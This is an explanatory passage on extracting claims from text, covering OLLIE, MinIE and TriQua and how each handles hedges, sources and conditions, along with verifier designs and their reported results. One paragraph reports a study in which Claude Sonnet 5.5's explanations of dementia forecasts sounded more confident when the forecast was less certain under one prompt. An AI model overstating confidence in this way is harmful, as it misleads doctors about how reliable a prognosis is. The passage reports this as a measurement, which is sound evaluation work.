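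OLLIE, a program from 2012, automatically attaches labels similar to those that people made for FactBank. It performs open information extraction, which turns sentences into triples of subject, relation and object without a fixed list of relations. Mausam, Schmitz and colleagues (2012) point out in *Open Language Learning for Information Extraction* that earlier programs extracted "the earth is the center of the universe" from a sentence saying that early astronomers believed it. OLLIE extracts the same triple but adds an AttributedTo field containing "believe" and "early astronomers". A second field, ClausalModifier, holds conditions such as "if he wins five key states".

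OLLIE fills these fields from the grammar of the sentence. If the triple comes from a clause that completes another verb, as in "believed that ...", OLLIE looks for that verb in a list of verbs of communication and thought. It adds a ClausalModifier if a dependent clause begins with one of 16 listed terms, including "if", "when" and "because". For other doubtful contexts, a classifier lowers the triple's confidence score.

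Mausam and colleagues tested OLLIE on 300 sentences from news, Wikipedia and a biology textbook. The AttributedTo field corrected an error in 55% of the extractions that had it and introduced one in 3%. The ClausalModifier field corrected 21% and introduced no errors. Its lower correction rate is unsurprising, since clauses with "because" and "although" usually leave the main statement asserted, so omitting them does not make the triple wrong.

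These percentages are rough. Only 6% of sentences had an extraction with AttributedTo and 10% had one with ClausalModifier, or about 18 and 30 sentences if the shares refer to the same 300. Together, the two fields and the confidence classifier raised the area under OLLIE's precision-yield curve by 19%. This measure combines accuracy with the number of correct extractions. About 14% of the remaining errors came from missed context.

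OLLIE's attribution rule requires a verb, so it would miss "according to a local newspaper". MinIE (Gashteovski, Gemulla and del Corro, 2017) has a separate rule for "according to". It also removes hedges and negation from the triple and stores them as labels. For example, it reduces "Superman probably does not live in Metropolis" to the triple "Superman, does live in, Metropolis" and labels it negative because of "not" and possible because of "probably".

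MinIE labels the certainty and polarity of a source separately from those of the statement, so it can distinguish "says" from "believes" and record "never said". But it has only two levels of certainty for a statement, so "probably" and "possibly" receive the same label. A later step can recover the difference because MinIE stores the word it removed. MinIE also treats "can" as a sign of possibility, so it would label "The engine can reach 200 km/h" as uncertain. Unlike OLLIE, it has no field for conditions.

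MinIE removes only the words on its lists. If the lists lack a negation, or an unusual hedge in the relation, it stays in the triple and the extraction is still correct. A language model that writes the content and the labels from scratch, however, could omit a hedge from both. An extractor that fills in the bridge record should therefore delete a word from the content only after storing it in a field.

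In experiments on several datasets, Gashteovski and colleagues found that MinIE matched or exceeded the precision and recall of most earlier systems while producing shorter triples. That result covers the extractions as a whole and does not show how often the certainty label was right.

### TriQua's triples and qualifiers

FactBank, OLLIE and MinIE were built for ordinary written text. TriQua (2026) applies a similar structure to language model answers. It writes each claim as a triple and, where necessary, adds qualifiers such as time, place, cause or condition.

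Unlike MinIE, TriQua keeps hedges in the triple. Its prompt instructs the extractor to leave negation and words such as "can" and "may" inside the relation, and not to "strip grammatical markers or tense to create qualifiers". Applied by hand to the bridge answer, the rules for wording give:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena Marsh | probably designed | the bridge | None |
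| A local newspaper | reported | two workers died during construction of the bridge | None |
| The span of the bridge | is | 310 metres | Condition: if the 1928 survey is accurate |

TriQua therefore combines two of the repairs by keeping the hedge and the source in the claim's wording and storing the condition in a separate field.

The first row might never appear, because the prompt also excludes speculation. One worked example returns an empty list for an opinion that a city plan "will likely destroy local businesses". Another keeps the statement that a chemical is "potentially carcinogenic". The prompt does not explain the difference, so the sentence about Marsh could be kept or dropped. The prompt excludes statements about what a model cannot find, so the admission about funding should be dropped.

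TriQua's scoring rule works better for dates than for conditions. It counts the triple as one unit and each qualifier as another, and the verifier marks the parts that are wrong. An answer with the right event and the wrong year can earn half credit. But if the 1928 survey was wrong about the span, a verifier could mark both units as errors, even though the writer asserted neither.

Liu and colleagues tested extraction on 200 GPT-4 answers from LongFact, using two language models as judges. The judges rated 98.1% and 98.5% of TriQua's claims as entailed by the source text, compared with 95.7% and 97.0% of VeriScore's. RefChecker, which writes triples without qualifiers, scored 90.6% and 92.9%. All three systems scored above 99% on the simpler ChatGPT biographies, so qualifiers mattered mainly in complex text.

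The judges also looked for misused qualifiers, meaning those that changed the meaning or made checking unreliable. They found misuse rates of 1.1% to 2.2%, but agreed only moderately on which cases were misuse (kappa of about 0.4). These are the most relevant results on model answers, but they do not separate hedges, sources and conditions from dates and places. They also cover only the claims that TriQua extracted, so a hedged statement that it discarded would not count as an error.

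### Comparing stated confidence with measured uncertainty

A certainty field is most useful when the evaluator can compare it with something. Kamalov (2026) made such a comparison for medical reports in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*. A forecasting model estimated whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Four language models then explained its forecasts in short reports for doctors. The experiment examined what happens when some test results, such as brain scans, are missing.

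A separate language model split each report into claims and labelled each one by type. A fixed word list sorted claims about confidence into four levels. To measure uncertainty, Kamalov trained five versions of the forecasting model, calculated how much their predictions varied, and divided the results into quarters. Stated confidence should correlate negatively with this variation.

The correlation between forecast uncertainty and how confident the report sounded was between −0.18 and −0.43 for the three open models, depending on the instructions. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was +0.75 when the prompt named the missing tests, so its reports sounded more confident when the forecast was less certain. The correlation was −0.53 with a fixed template for the report, and −0.69 when the checker also returned failed claims for revision.

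The comparison could reveal this reversal only because it recorded confidence separately. But the language models received the forecasting model's uncertainty as part of their input, so the check measured whether they passed on a number correctly, not whether they recognised the limits of their own knowledge. An ordinary chatbot answer has no such number, so an evaluator would have to estimate one, for example by sampling repeated answers. A correlation also shows only whether confidence moves in the right direction, so reports that were always one level too confident could have the same correlation as correct ones.

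The word list agreed well with two language model judges (weighted kappas of 0.77 and 0.78), but Kamalov could make these comparisons on only 22 of 180 reports and 29 of 240. The two judges could be compared with each other on 158 of the same 180 reports, so the word list probably assigned no confidence level to most reports in which both judges found one. A fixed list can be accurate about the phrases it contains and still miss most of the ways a writer expresses confidence.

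Some claims went unchecked because the extractor failed to produce usable claims from 4.2% of the open models' reports and 1.2% of Claude's, and 6% of the extracted claims did not fit any of the types.

### Showing the verifier the source sentence

The remaining fix is to give the verifier the original sentence along with the claim, without changing the extractor. The verifier receives "Elena Marsh designed the bridge" together with "It was probably designed by Elena Marsh", and judges the claim with the degree of certainty that the sentence expresses. This also works for hedges that no word list contains, since the verifier has the original wording.

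The verifier needs clear instructions for using the sentence a claim came from. It must judge only that claim, or an error elsewhere in the sentence could count against every claim taken from it. It must not treat the sentence as evidence that the claim is true. It still needs a rule for what evidence supports a claim hedged with "probably". These risks follow from the design, and no study appears to have measured how often verifiers make such mistakes.

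The closest evidence is an experiment by Liu and colleagues that compared extraction with judging a whole claim directly. They used short claims from existing fact-checking datasets, each with evidence supplied. They measured how well each method classified the claims using F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Method | Larger Qwen3.5 model | Smaller Qwen3.5 model |
|---|---|---|
| No extraction | 86.2% | 87.6% |
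| TriQua | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| VeriScore | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| RefChecker | 81.1% | 81.5% |

Verification worked best overall when the verifier judged the original wording, but the experiment did not test giving it both the sentence and an extracted claim. The advantage may also have little to do with hedges. TriQua was too strict because it rejected a whole claim if the verifier rejected any part of it. Liu and colleagues examined 50 errors made with the smaller model and attributed them mainly to this strictness and to faulty or ambiguous labels in the datasets. The experiment also required no search, so it could not show any benefit from using smaller claims as queries.

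Giving the verifier the source sentence with each claim makes each check longer, because the verifier has to reread the sentence for every claim taken from it. The claims themselves would still lack their hedges, so anyone who used the list without the sentences would see guesses presented as facts. One sentence may also not be enough, because the only hedge may be in a heading or an earlier sentence.

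### Deciding scope and adding a second pass

None of these repairs determines which words a hedge or source applies to. The extractor still has to make that choice, or the verifier does if it is given the original sentence. A record at least lets a person see the choice and correct it.

People also find this kind of annotation difficult. Goldin and colleagues had three annotators label 100 parliamentary sentences using a scheme with separate fields for confidence, polarity, hedges and sources. All three agreed on the set of claims in only 65 sentences. Within those 65, complete agreement on the group of fields that included confidence and polarity was relatively low, partly because a single different entry counted as disagreement on the whole group.

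A developer could add a second model to find hedges that the extractor missed, but it might also mark words that aren't hedges. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of models on transcripts of people retelling a cartoon. With three examples in its prompt, GPT-4o found 85% of the hedges, but only 61% of the items it marked were hedges. A much smaller BERT model trained on the transcripts found 93% of the hedges, and 88% of the items it marked were correct.

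If GPT-4o's rates applied to the 100-claim example, the second pass would find 34 of the 40 hedged claims and wrongly mark about 21 of the 60 unhedged ones as hedged. The rates for factual answers could be very different because Paige and colleagues counted conversational uses of "like" and "just" as hedges, written answers contain fewer such words than spoken stories, and newer models may perform better.
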